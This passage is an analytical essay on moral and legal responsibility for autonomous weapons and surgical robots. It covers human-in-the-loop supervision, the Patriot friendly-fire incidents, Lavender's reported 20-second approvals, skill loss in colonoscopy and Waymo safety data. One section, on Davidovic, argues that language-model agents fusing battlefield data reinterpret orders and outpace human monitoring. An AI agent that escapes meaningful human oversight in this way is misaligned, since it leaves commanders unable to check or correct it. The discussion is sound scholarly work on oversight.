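Himmelreich defends the commander's responsibility more directly, through a definition of control. A commander controls an outcome if two things are true in all relevantly similar situations:

1. If she gave a certain order, the outcome would occur.
2. If she didn't give it, the outcome would not occur.

Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it mistakes surrendering soldiers for fighters and bombs them. She didn't control that bombing, because in a similar situation the drone might have bombed someone else, or nobody. Himmelreich argues that she still had enough control to be responsible, because she controlled whether there was any risk of a bombing.

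In one of his examples, a killer uses a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but no one would excuse him for that reason. In another, the leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. She may have been right to send them, but she still has to explain her decision, and perhaps apologise. Likewise, a commander can be answerable for a drone's mistake without being blameworthy.

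This is probably the best of the replies, because it holds the commander responsible without implying that she chose the victims. But it makes her responsible for taking the risk, not for the deaths. If two commanders take the same risk and only one's drone bombs anyone, both are responsible for the same thing. Relatives who ask why these men died will learn why the commander launched the drone, but there may be no more specific explanation. The two cases also differ, because Himmelreich's drone makes a mistake, whereas Sparrow's aircraft attacks soldiers it has correctly identified as surrendering.

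Responsibility usually requires knowledge as well as control. If a weapon has had only a handful of realistic trials, nobody can tell the commander how large a risk she is taking. Launching it anyway looks reckless in itself, so not knowing the risk may not excuse her.

### The people behind the program

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), by the philosopher Michael Robillard, argues that Sparrow's argument relies on an incoherent idea, a weapon that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. Either the weapon is a real agent, which can bear responsibility and to which we may owe something, or the decisions belong to the people who built and programmed it. Robillard describes the second possibility as "no killer robots, just us" in his post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017). *What's So Bad About Killer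 Robots?* (2018) similarly treats the weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers made.

A six-year-old seems to be a counterexample, since she makes decisions without being fully responsible for them. Even if Robillard is right about machines, "just us" doesn't identify which people are responsible. Hundreds of people may have written the software, chosen the data, approved the tests and planned the mission, and each contribution may have been small and seemed reasonable at the time.

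Armies already divide responsibility among many people, and Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command can do the same for autonomous weapons. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. An officer who volunteered for this would have a strong reason to insist on good testing. Her consent would also make it less unfair to punish her for what she couldn't control, though agreeing to be punished for a massacre wouldn't make her guilty of it.

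Records may help identify who is responsible. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that human decisions in combat have always been opaque, and that an AI system can log what information it considered and which options it rejected. The log provides evidence for holding the commander to account and doesn't excuse her. That evidence would be useful if she had ignored a warning, but if she had done everything properly, even a perfect log would only confirm it.

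The state that fields a weapon can be responsible even when no individual is. Under the law of war, a state answers for violations by its armed forces, whether a soldier or a machine selected the target, and may have to pay compensation. But a state can't be imprisoned, and victims usually depend on their own government to press the claim.

### One injury, four suspects

Suppose a robot like SRT-H is removing a gallbladder from a living patient while a surgeon supervises. In this patient the artery crosses the bile duct, and the robot clips the duct by mistake. The company that built the robot had trained it on laboratory recordings that left out organs with abnormal anatomy.

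The surgeon is the most obvious person to hold responsible. According to Lee and colleagues, the FDA has since 2015 preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", which implies that the surgeon is always in direct control and entirely responsible for safety. Surgeons review and decide what the level 2 and 3 robots now on sale should do, but Lee and colleagues doubt that this arrangement will be enough at higher levels of autonomy. In this case, the surgeon is at fault if she could see the crossing and let the robot carry on, but she has a good defence if tissue hid the crossing or the clip closed before she could react.

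The hospital chose the robot, trained the staff and decided which patients were suitable. If the manual ruled out patients with abnormal anatomy and a scan had shown the crossing, the hospital shares the blame. The manufacturer is at fault if it knew about the missing anatomy and didn't test for it or mention it in the manual. The laboratory had good research reasons for leaving those organs out. If it disclosed the omission, as Hansen and colleagues did with their dataset, it gave the manufacturer adequate warning.

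Tracing the injury this way often leads to someone who had a warning and didn't act on it or pass it on. Khanna and colleagues leave open whether the manufacturer, the hospital or the surgeon should answer for a robot's error. There may be no general answer, because responsibility depends on who knew what. Sometimes none of the four did anything wrong, because the warning reached everyone, the scan looked normal, and the surgeon watched carefully.

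The question is hard partly because "responsible" has several meanings. In a 2019 paper on legal, regulatory and ethical frameworks for autonomous robotic surgery, Shane O'Sullivan and colleagues separated accountability, liability and culpability. Roughly, accountability means being able to explain what happened, liability means owing damages in law, and culpability means deserving blame or punishment. The robot's records could explain the clip and an insurer could pay for it, even if nobody deserved punishment. O'Sullivan and colleagues found culpability the least clear of the three and considered it unthinkable that the machines of the time could be culpable.

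### Blame falls on the nearest person

In practice, people may blame someone even when no one is at fault. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation instead.

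One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. They then cut back the emergency cooling. Many accounts blamed the operators, although the control room's instruments had misled them.

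Elish studied a few well-known accidents, so her work shows how this can happen but not how often. The surgeon who supervised our robot is in a similar position. She was in the room, her name is on the consent form, and surgeons tend to accept final responsibility. The engineers who decided what the robot would show her are much harder for a patient to find. A responsibility gap can therefore lead someone to take blame they don't deserve, which is the opposite of what Sparrow feared.

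### What the new European law covers

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, makes it easier to hold the manufacturer liable. The EU adopted it in 2024, and it came into force that December. It applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law, so a robot that a hospital bought in 2025 generally stays under the old rules.

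The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or its causal role if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the claim is likely to be true. In judging whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to learn after the sale. A manufacturer therefore can't escape simply by pointing out that the robot changed its own behaviour, which was the problem with Matthias's lift. (The executive would still get nothing, because the directive doesn't cover a missed business deal.)

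The data supplier's liability is less clear. The directive covers makers of components, including intangible ones, but it doesn't treat mere information as a product, and training recordings could arguably count as either components or information. An injury is also compensable only if the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, so a robot that clips the wrong tube once in 10,000 operations might not qualify. Even if the product was defective, manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence.

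Negligence claims against the surgeon or the hospital still depend on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had caused harm through an AI system. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

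### Does compensation close the gap?

Some countries go further than the EU. New Zealand's public accident scheme, for example, covers many injuries from medical treatment even if nobody was at fault and no device was defective. Matthias mentions that societies already use insurance and taxes to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. They could do the same for accidents involving robots.

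For surgery, this could close most of the gap. The patient whose bile duct the robot clipped needs a repair operation, money to live on while she recovers, and an explanation. She may also want to know that the next patient will be safer, which requires an investigation. If it finds that no one was careless, it isn't clear that she is still missing anything, because no one was guilty. The danger is that payment replaces the investigation, since a manufacturer with good insurance might find it cheaper to pay for injuries than to correct a fault it knows about.

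Payment does less for the families of the soldiers in the column. They didn't accept the risk in exchange for a possible benefit, and the state that owes them an explanation sent the weapon there to kill. Sparrow wants someone to take responsibility for the decision to end a life, and payment from a defence ministry doesn't meet that demand. A commander who has to explain publicly why she launched the drone comes closer to meeting it, even if she didn't know who would be in the column.

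Better machines would reduce the number of these deaths, but they could also make it harder to hold anyone responsible for the rest. An officer who launches a drone that hits a civilian in one attack out of ten is easy to blame. If the rate is one in 10,000, and lower than for any soldiers she could have sent instead, it is hard to say what she did wrong.

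## Does a human supervisor solve the problem?

Officers and surgeons who have to answer for what a machine does have good reason to want a way to stop it. Putting a person in charge of the machine might meet most of the objections so far if that person could catch its errors, make the moral judgements and take responsibility. However, people often supervise machines badly, and some machines give a supervisor very little to do.

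### Approving, vetoing and launching

Military writers distinguish three arrangements by the person's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting:

- a person *in the loop* approves each action before the machine takes it;
- a person *on the loop* watches the machine act and can veto or stop it;
- a person *out of the loop* sets the task and leaves the rest to the machine.

An operator who confirms each target that a drone proposes is in the loop. A crew that has switched the Phalanx to automatic and a surgeon watching a robot mill bone are both on the loop. Once the Harpy starts searching for radars, its crew are effectively out of the loop.

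The arrangements differ most when the person does nothing. If an operator in the loop is distracted, the drone doesn't fire, whereas a machine with a distracted supervisor on the loop carries on, even if it is making a mistake. Requiring approval isn't always safer, though, because a missile may hit the ship while the gun waits for a distracted officer.

The labels also don't show how well the person decides. The philosophical paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that someone can be in the loop and only press a button when a light comes on.

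### What makes control meaningful?

Campaigners and diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control" for the kind of control they want people to keep over weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define it well enough for engineers to design for it. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the way people decide, which gives them two conditions:

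1. **Tracking.** The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that those reasons depend on.
2. **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, and must also understand that others may hold her responsible for its effects.

Tracking concerns what the system would do if the facts were different, so a good record doesn't prove it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves in its examples were standing in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

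The Harpy's crew want to attack radars that serve the enemy's air defences, and the weapon responds to a radar's signal. Over an empty desert, it usually attacks what the crew would want it to attack. But if the radar is on the hospital roof, the crew would want to hold back and the Harpy would attack anyway. It therefore meets the tracking condition in some places but not others. The crew can improve their control by restricting where they send it, just as a city could give self-driving cars their own lanes. The Harpy meets the tracing condition if the officer who launches it knows that it can't detect a hospital and expects to answer for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with Asaro here, because their conditions don't require anyone to approve the individual strike.

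The imagined gallbladder robot that clipped the bile duct may also have failed the tracking condition. A surgeon clips a tube because she has identified it, but the robot might have learned to choose a tube by its position, and nobody would notice the difference in patients with ordinary anatomy.

Tracing could fail in the same operation if the engineers know that the robot never trained on unusual anatomy but assume the surgeon will deal with it, while the surgeon knows she is responsible but overestimates the robot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and commanders, and conclude that a weapon can be outside meaningful human control even if everyone means well. They also doubt that commanders will always be able to do their part, because before launching a weapon, an officer may have to judge its accuracy, its ability to follow the law, the risk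 of enemy tampering and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

Under this account, control doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can be in full control of it. The account also leaves open whose reasons count and how reliably a system has to respond to them, so two people could accept both conditions and still disagree about the Harpy. It is useful in practice because it gives an investigator something to check beyond whether a person was present.

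### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March, one hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because of how it was flying. The Tornado also did not reply to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The battery's crew thought a missile was coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and had spent much less time on spotting false alarms.

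Ten days later, a Patriot battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The result was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The allies flew tens of thousands of sorties over Iraq and the Iraqis fired few missiles, so nearly everything the radars detected was friendly. Even a very low misclassification rate was therefore likely to produce some false alarms, as with the program that searched a town for lawful targets. Trusting the software might have been sensible under a heavy missile attack.

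A more sceptical crew might still have fired at the Tornado. They couldn't see the aircraft, and their screen showed the software's interpretation of the radar data. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the airspace. The crew needed information from outside the system they were checking to reject its classification.

These two cases don't show how often supervision fails, because when a crew correctly holds its fire, there is no wreckage to investigate.

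### Twenty seconds per target

The Patriot crews had little time because they thought they were under attack. Supervisors can also run short of time when an army asks them to approve a great many targets. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using Lavender, the program that ranks people, to choose whom to kill in Gaza. The report relied on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). One source, quoted by Longreads (2024), called the human staff a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male.

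GZERO Media puts Lavender's reported error rate at 10 per cent and the number of potential targets at 37,000. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target could approve 180 an hour. If a tenth were errors, about 18 would be people the army had no reason to attack. Checking their sex would catch any women among them, but none of the men.

The army disputes the report. It said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" (The Washington Times, 2024). It also told the Guardian that Lavender was simply a database, according to The Conversation. GZERO Media notes that the army did not deny to CNN that Lavender existed. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection, but concludes that Israel's use of AI in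 the war was more about speed than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

The 20-second figure comes from a single anonymous source, so it is not a measured average. The source's account is compatible with Israel's assurance that a human approves every strike, since someone could have approved each one without learning anything that might have led them to refuse.

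### Do doctors lose skill when a machine helps?

A supervisor may also have to take over, and relying on a machine could weaken the skills needed to do so. The best-known evidence in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four centres in Poland introduced software that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. It was on some days and off others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

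Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working unaided, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the software arrived (226 of 795) and in 22.4 per cent afterwards (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it.

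The comparison has weaknesses because patients were not assigned to the two periods at random. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which can affect how much they find.

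Another reason for caution is that even with the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had any software. That difference could be chance, but it could also mean that something other than lost skill, such as a change in the patients, had lowered the figures for everybody.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after they had given it up. The trial counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

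| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement with AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before, although some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase.

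Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would not help a supervisor much, because she works with the machine every day and has to take over without warning. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study and calls it an early signal. Neither study measured whether doctors noticed the software's mistakes, so the results are more relevant to taking over from a machine than to watching it.

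### When an agent chooses the evidence

Even an officer with plenty of time and skill can judge only the evidence she has. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that some agents built on language models should not select and combine that evidence for lethal attacks. The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Davidovic is mainly concerned with data fusion, an early step in which software combines drone video, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture.

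Conventional software for this job follows priorities that people set in advance, such as raising an alert when something crosses a perimeter. A language-model agent can take an order in ordinary words. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander believes a hostage is in one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. Davidovic identifies four features that make such agents useful, and argues that each moves judgement from people to the machine.

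An agent with initiative decides when it has enough evidence, when to send another drone, and when to ask a person. In older systems, people set the confidence level below which the software had to ask a person. Programmers could give the agent a similar rule, but Davidovic thinks the language model would then have to interpret the rule.

When reports conflict, the agent has to interpret them. A drone may show four vehicles while a patrol describes a small convoy and an intercepted fuel request doesn't match either. The agent could average the reports, discard one, or conclude that the enemy is hiding trucks. The officer sees its conclusion, but the model may be too opaque for her to find out why the agent reached that conclusion rather than another.

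Because the agent is goal-seeking, it also breaks an order into smaller goals and changes their priority as the situation changes. An order to keep control of the air over a sector might become a list of areas to watch and aircraft to intercept. The commander didn't choose that list, which reflects the model's interpretation of her order.

The agent's memory also affects its assessments. Suppose it rated an area as low-risk six hours ago, but a new radar pattern resembles one that came before an earlier ambush. It may now rate the area as dangerous, even if nothing looks different to the officer. She may be unable to tell whether the agent remembered something important or made a mistake.

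Davidovic proposes, as a modest minimum, that human judgement must form part of the ordinary explanation of why this target was hit and not another. She argues that data fusion usually supplies much of that explanation. If an agent does the fusion, the people involved no longer meet that minimum, and the arrangement is incompatible with the "context-appropriate human judgment and control" that negotiators in Geneva have called for.

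But a commander has never sifted all the raw data herself. She relies on intelligence officers who take initiative, interpret reports, set their own smaller goals and remember earlier battles. So the argument has to be that nobody makes the judgement any more, rather than that the commander has lost a judgement she used to make. Whether that matters depends on what the human judgement was for. If it was for safety, a sufficiently accurate agent would resolve the objection. If people wanted someone to be responsible, or thought that the dignity of those killed required human judgement, accuracy alone wouldn't be enough. Davidovic lists all these purposes but doesn't choose between them.

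She also acknowledges that little is known about actual use. Her main example is Lattice, a battle-management system from the American company Anduril, and she says there is no public evidence that it has a language-model agent at its core. But the US Department of Defense's January 2026 strategy plans for AI agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

### Testing, monitoring and the last word

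Critics could reply that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that a person needn't make every decision, but says that at some point human intentions are too far from the outcome to explain it. Davidovic's argument is convincing for an agent that changes its plans and remembers earlier missions, since its testers can't have seen most of the situations its memory will create. It is less convincing if the army clears the agent's memory before each mission and limits the agent to one kind of question, because testing could then cover much more of what the agent will do. These limits would also make the agent less useful.

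Davidovic finds it hard to imagine monitoring such an agent live without using another agent, because it makes too many decisions too quickly for a person to follow. The people in charge would then be judging whether the second agent was working properly rather than whether a truck holds a hostage. She seems right about monitoring everything as it happens, but an officer could still check the original video and messages behind a single proposed strike. That might take an hour, so the army would give up some of the speed it bought the agent for.

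The remaining reply is that a human still decides whether to attack. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect was seen nearby and owns the kind of gun used in the crime, but leaves out a video that gives him an alibi. She charges an innocent man. Although she signed the papers, the officer's omission best explains the mistake.

The comparison fits an officer who has 20 seconds and only the agent's summary. But a good prosecutor can ask for the rest of the file, and an officer with time and access to the original data could do the same. The officer may also refuse a strike for reasons unrelated to the agent's evidence, such as knowing that families are sheltering next door. So Davidovic overstates the problem when she says that the human presence becomes ineffectual for almost any purpose. She has shown that a person giving final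 approval can't make up for missing evidence without some other way to find it.

Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic. She would rather have governments stop relying on human judgement where it can't work, test the agents much more thoroughly, and build in safeguards that don't depend on a language model's interpretation.

### When can a supervisor help?

A supervisor can prevent harm only if she has time to intervene and can see that something is wrong. If she is late, it helps if the damage is reversible. A surgeon beside one robot is usually much better placed than an operator responsible for 20 drones:

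| | Surgeon with one robot | Operator with 20 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Time to intervene | Often several seconds, and the robot can pause between steps | Perhaps seconds per strike, with other drones waiting |
| Visibility of errors | Sees the tissue and knows the patient, unless blood hides the wound | Sees video from a distance and may not know who is in it |
| Reversibility | Can redo a stitch, but not undo a cut duct | Can't undo a strike |
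| Taking over | Can retake the instruments | Can fly only one or two drones, and jamming may cut the link |

An operator may also have too many drones to supervise. Suppose each drone requests a decision once every ten minutes and each decision takes 30 seconds. With 20 drones, the operator is busy all the time. Requests will also bunch together, because drones that reach the same village will all detect people there at once. If five requests arrive together, the last waits two minutes before the operator looks at it. An army might deal with the delay by letting a drone attack if nobody answers in time. The operator could then veto an attack, but the drone would no longer need her approval, and she would be most likely to miss her chance to veto when the fighting was heaviest.

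The surgeon's advantages are smaller when a step is quick and irreversible. If a robot closes a clip within a second of choosing the wrong tube, she may recognise the mistake only as it happens. Engineers can make the robot wait for her approval before every clip and cut. On steps that she can easily redo, it would proceed unless she stopped it. The approvals would add little time to a gallbladder operation and give her the most control where an error does the most harm. In the rabbit appendectomies, the surgeon's keypress to start the cut served a similar purpose.

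A human supervisor's approval helps only if she checks what she is approving. *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, cites decades of research showing that people who oversee automated systems tend to lose track of what the system is doing and perform poorly when they have to step in. The society wants systems to show supervisors what they are doing, what they will do next and how well they can handle the situation ahead. That would help with errors the system can detect, but if a surgical robot misidentifies a duct with high confidence, it will not alert the supervisor to a problem.

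Better machines can also make supervision worse, because a supervisor who rarely sees an error may stop looking for one. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake in one operation out of 100 and an alert surgeon catches 90 per cent of these mistakes, so one patient in 1,000 is harmed. A new model makes the mistake in only one operation out of 500, but the surgeon has come to trust it and catches 40 per cent. About one patient in 830 is now harmed, although the robot makes a fifth as many mistakes. The figures are invented, but they show why a developer has to test the robot and the surgeon together.

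Hospitals could keep surgeons alert by occasionally simulating a robot's mistake, and keep their skills up by having them do some operations entirely by hand. But if the robot operates better than the surgeons do, patients who are given a surgeon so that she can stay in practice may reasonably object.

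## If machines did better than people, should the limits be lifted?

A patient who gets a human surgeon when a robot would have been safer has reason to complain about the rule that required one. Some supporters of autonomous weapons make a similar complaint on behalf of civilians. The argument runs as follows:

1. Soldiers and surgeons make mistakes that kill and injure people.
2. Autonomous machines could do the same work and harm fewer people.
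3. It is wrong to forbid the option that harms fewer people.
4. Therefore, once such machines exist, it is wrong to forbid them.

Nobody disputes that people make mistakes. The claim that machines would make fewer is a prediction, and it has to hold for the particular task, since a robot could be excellent at stitching bowel but dangerous near a bile duct. The third step is a moral claim, and people who object to autonomy in principle will reject it.

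### War without fear or anger

Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, argues that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it isn't sure the person ahead is a fighter. Engineers can build it without the fear and anger that lead some soldiers to take revenge. It can also combine information from more sensors than a person can, and do so faster.

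Arkin adds that robots needn't suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to make new information fit what they already believe. He cites the view that this tendency led the crew of the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He thinks armies might have a moral duty to use robots if they obeyed the law of war better than soldiers do.

Arkin does not think this will happen soon. He supports a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they meet international standards. Elsewhere he recommends them only for specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, where designers can foresee most of the moral questions.

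As evidence that many soldiers fall short, Arkin cites a US Army survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in 2006. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, through violence or by damaging their property, according to the news report *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007). Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Fewer than half of those surveyed would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops who had angry thoughts didn't act on them, which is hard to reconcile with the 10 per cent who said they had mistreated civilians.

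The survey is good evidence that people behave badly in war, but it doesn't show that machines would kill fewer civilians. The 10 per cent includes soldiers who only damaged property, so it isn't a count of unlawful killings. Anger also isn't the only cause of wrongful deaths. The Patriot crews who shot down allied aircraft had trusted a wrong classification, and a calm machine can classify things wrongly too. Machines may be prone to something like scenario fulfilment, as when Stadelmann's language model answered a familiar riddle instead of the question.

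Several of the advantages Arkin lists don't require autonomy. A pilot steering a drone from another continent is in no danger, so she can also wait to fire until she is sure of the target, and better sensors would help her do so. Autonomy adds speed, resistance to jamming and freedom from the pilot's emotions. A fair test would therefore compare an autonomous drone with a remotely piloted one, as well as with a frightened soldier at a checkpoint.

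Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) objects that removing people from the decision to use force would weaken protections for civilians that don't come from the law, such as compassion. Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse, and a government that expects them to refuse may never give the order. Arkin acknowledges that armies might not want robots that can refuse orders. A count of abuses also leaves out every occasion on which a soldier could lawfully have fired but chose not to.

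### The best surgeon, the average one or none

Surgeons differ a good deal in skill. Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, asked 20 surgeons in Michigan for a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing whose it was. The team then compared the ratings with the results of 10,343 patients:

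| Result | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Repeat operations | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Average length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

A robot with a complication rate of 10 per cent would be safer than the surgeons in the lowest quarter, but its rate would be nearly twice that of the surgeons in the highest.

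Surgeons' skill seems to matter less for some results. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* reports that a year after a gastric bypass, patients of the best- and worst-rated surgeons had lost about the same share of their excess weight. *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, which studied another weight-loss operation, found that skill had no significant effect on overall complications, although patients of the top-rated surgeons had fewer haemorrhages and repeat operations. There may also be less to gain where most surgeons already do well. *Which surgeon demographic factors influence postoperative complication rates after total knee arthroplasty* reports that at leading American hospitals, surgeons' complication rates after knee replacement averaged 2.24 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 0.45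 percentage points.

The best surgeon can't operate on everybody, so if robots had to match her, many patients would be left with a surgeon who was worse than the robot. If robots only had to beat the average, patients of the best surgeons could end up worse off. A patient needs the robot to be compared with whoever would otherwise operate. A hospital might not know how good that surgeon is, because good overall results can hide a surgeon with poor ones, as happened at the hospital in *Hospital versus individual surgeon’s performance in laparoscopic hysterectomy*. The alternative could also be a surgeon with software that warns her before she cuts the wrong structure, and if she did as well as the robot, a ban on autonomy would cause no additional deaths.

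For many people the alternative is no operation at all. In 2015 the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery estimated that 4.8 billion people had no access to essential surgical care. Nepogodiev, Picciochi and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical health policy 2025–35*, say nobody has updated the modelling since, but they think improvement is unlikely. They estimate that at least 160 million needed operations a year are now not performed, up from the Commission's 143 million. *Documenting lancet core surgical indicator on volumes*, a 2026 review, puts the avoidable deaths at about 4.7 million a year.

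A robot worse than an average surgeon could still save many lives where there is no surgeon. But the 4.8 billion also includes people who couldn't reach a hospital in time, couldn't afford the operation or couldn't get it done safely. Rudolfson, Shrime and Alkire (2023) calculate in *Modelling why 70 per cent of the world’s population lack access* that 60 per cent of those without access face at least two of these four problems, and that cost has an outsized influence. The robot would have to be cheap, and it would still need electricity, sterile instruments and someone to give the anaesthetic.

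Surgeons could also operate remotely through robots. *Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures* reports that over a third of counties in the United States have no surgeon. Remote surgery would help there, but every operation would still take up a surgeon's time, whereas a robot that needed no supervision could increase the number of operations the world can perform.

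It would be hard to check how well such robots performed in the places that need them most. Nepogodiev and colleagues found national figures on deaths after surgery for only 62 countries. A government might also use a second-rate robot as an excuse not to train surgeons, and its citizens could still be relying on the robot long after they might have had something better.

### What driverless cars changed

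Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), compares 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving, using police crash reports and state mileage figures. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the cars had 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries, 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections and 92 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers.

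Waymo has since published figures up to June 2026, covering 271.3 million miles. It reports about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

The company has an interest in these numbers, but independent researchers have also found a large benefit. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers. The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, so the result depends partly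 on those judgements.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions two other limitations. The cars didn't use freeways during the study, and they often drove empty, so fewer people could be injured. Empty cars probably don't explain most of the benefit, though, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the company reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed.

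With this much data, critics can accept that the cars crash less and still dispute the standard of comparison. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues for comparing driverless taxis with buses instead, because drivers die at ten times the rate of people on public transport.

Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, and police reports cover human drivers' crashes over billions more, but the company says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths. Comparison is harder in surgery, because a robot gets only one trial per patient and operations differ much more than miles do. Complications may also appear weeks later, and sicker patients do worse whoever operates. Registries like the one in Michigan at least show how human surgeons perform.

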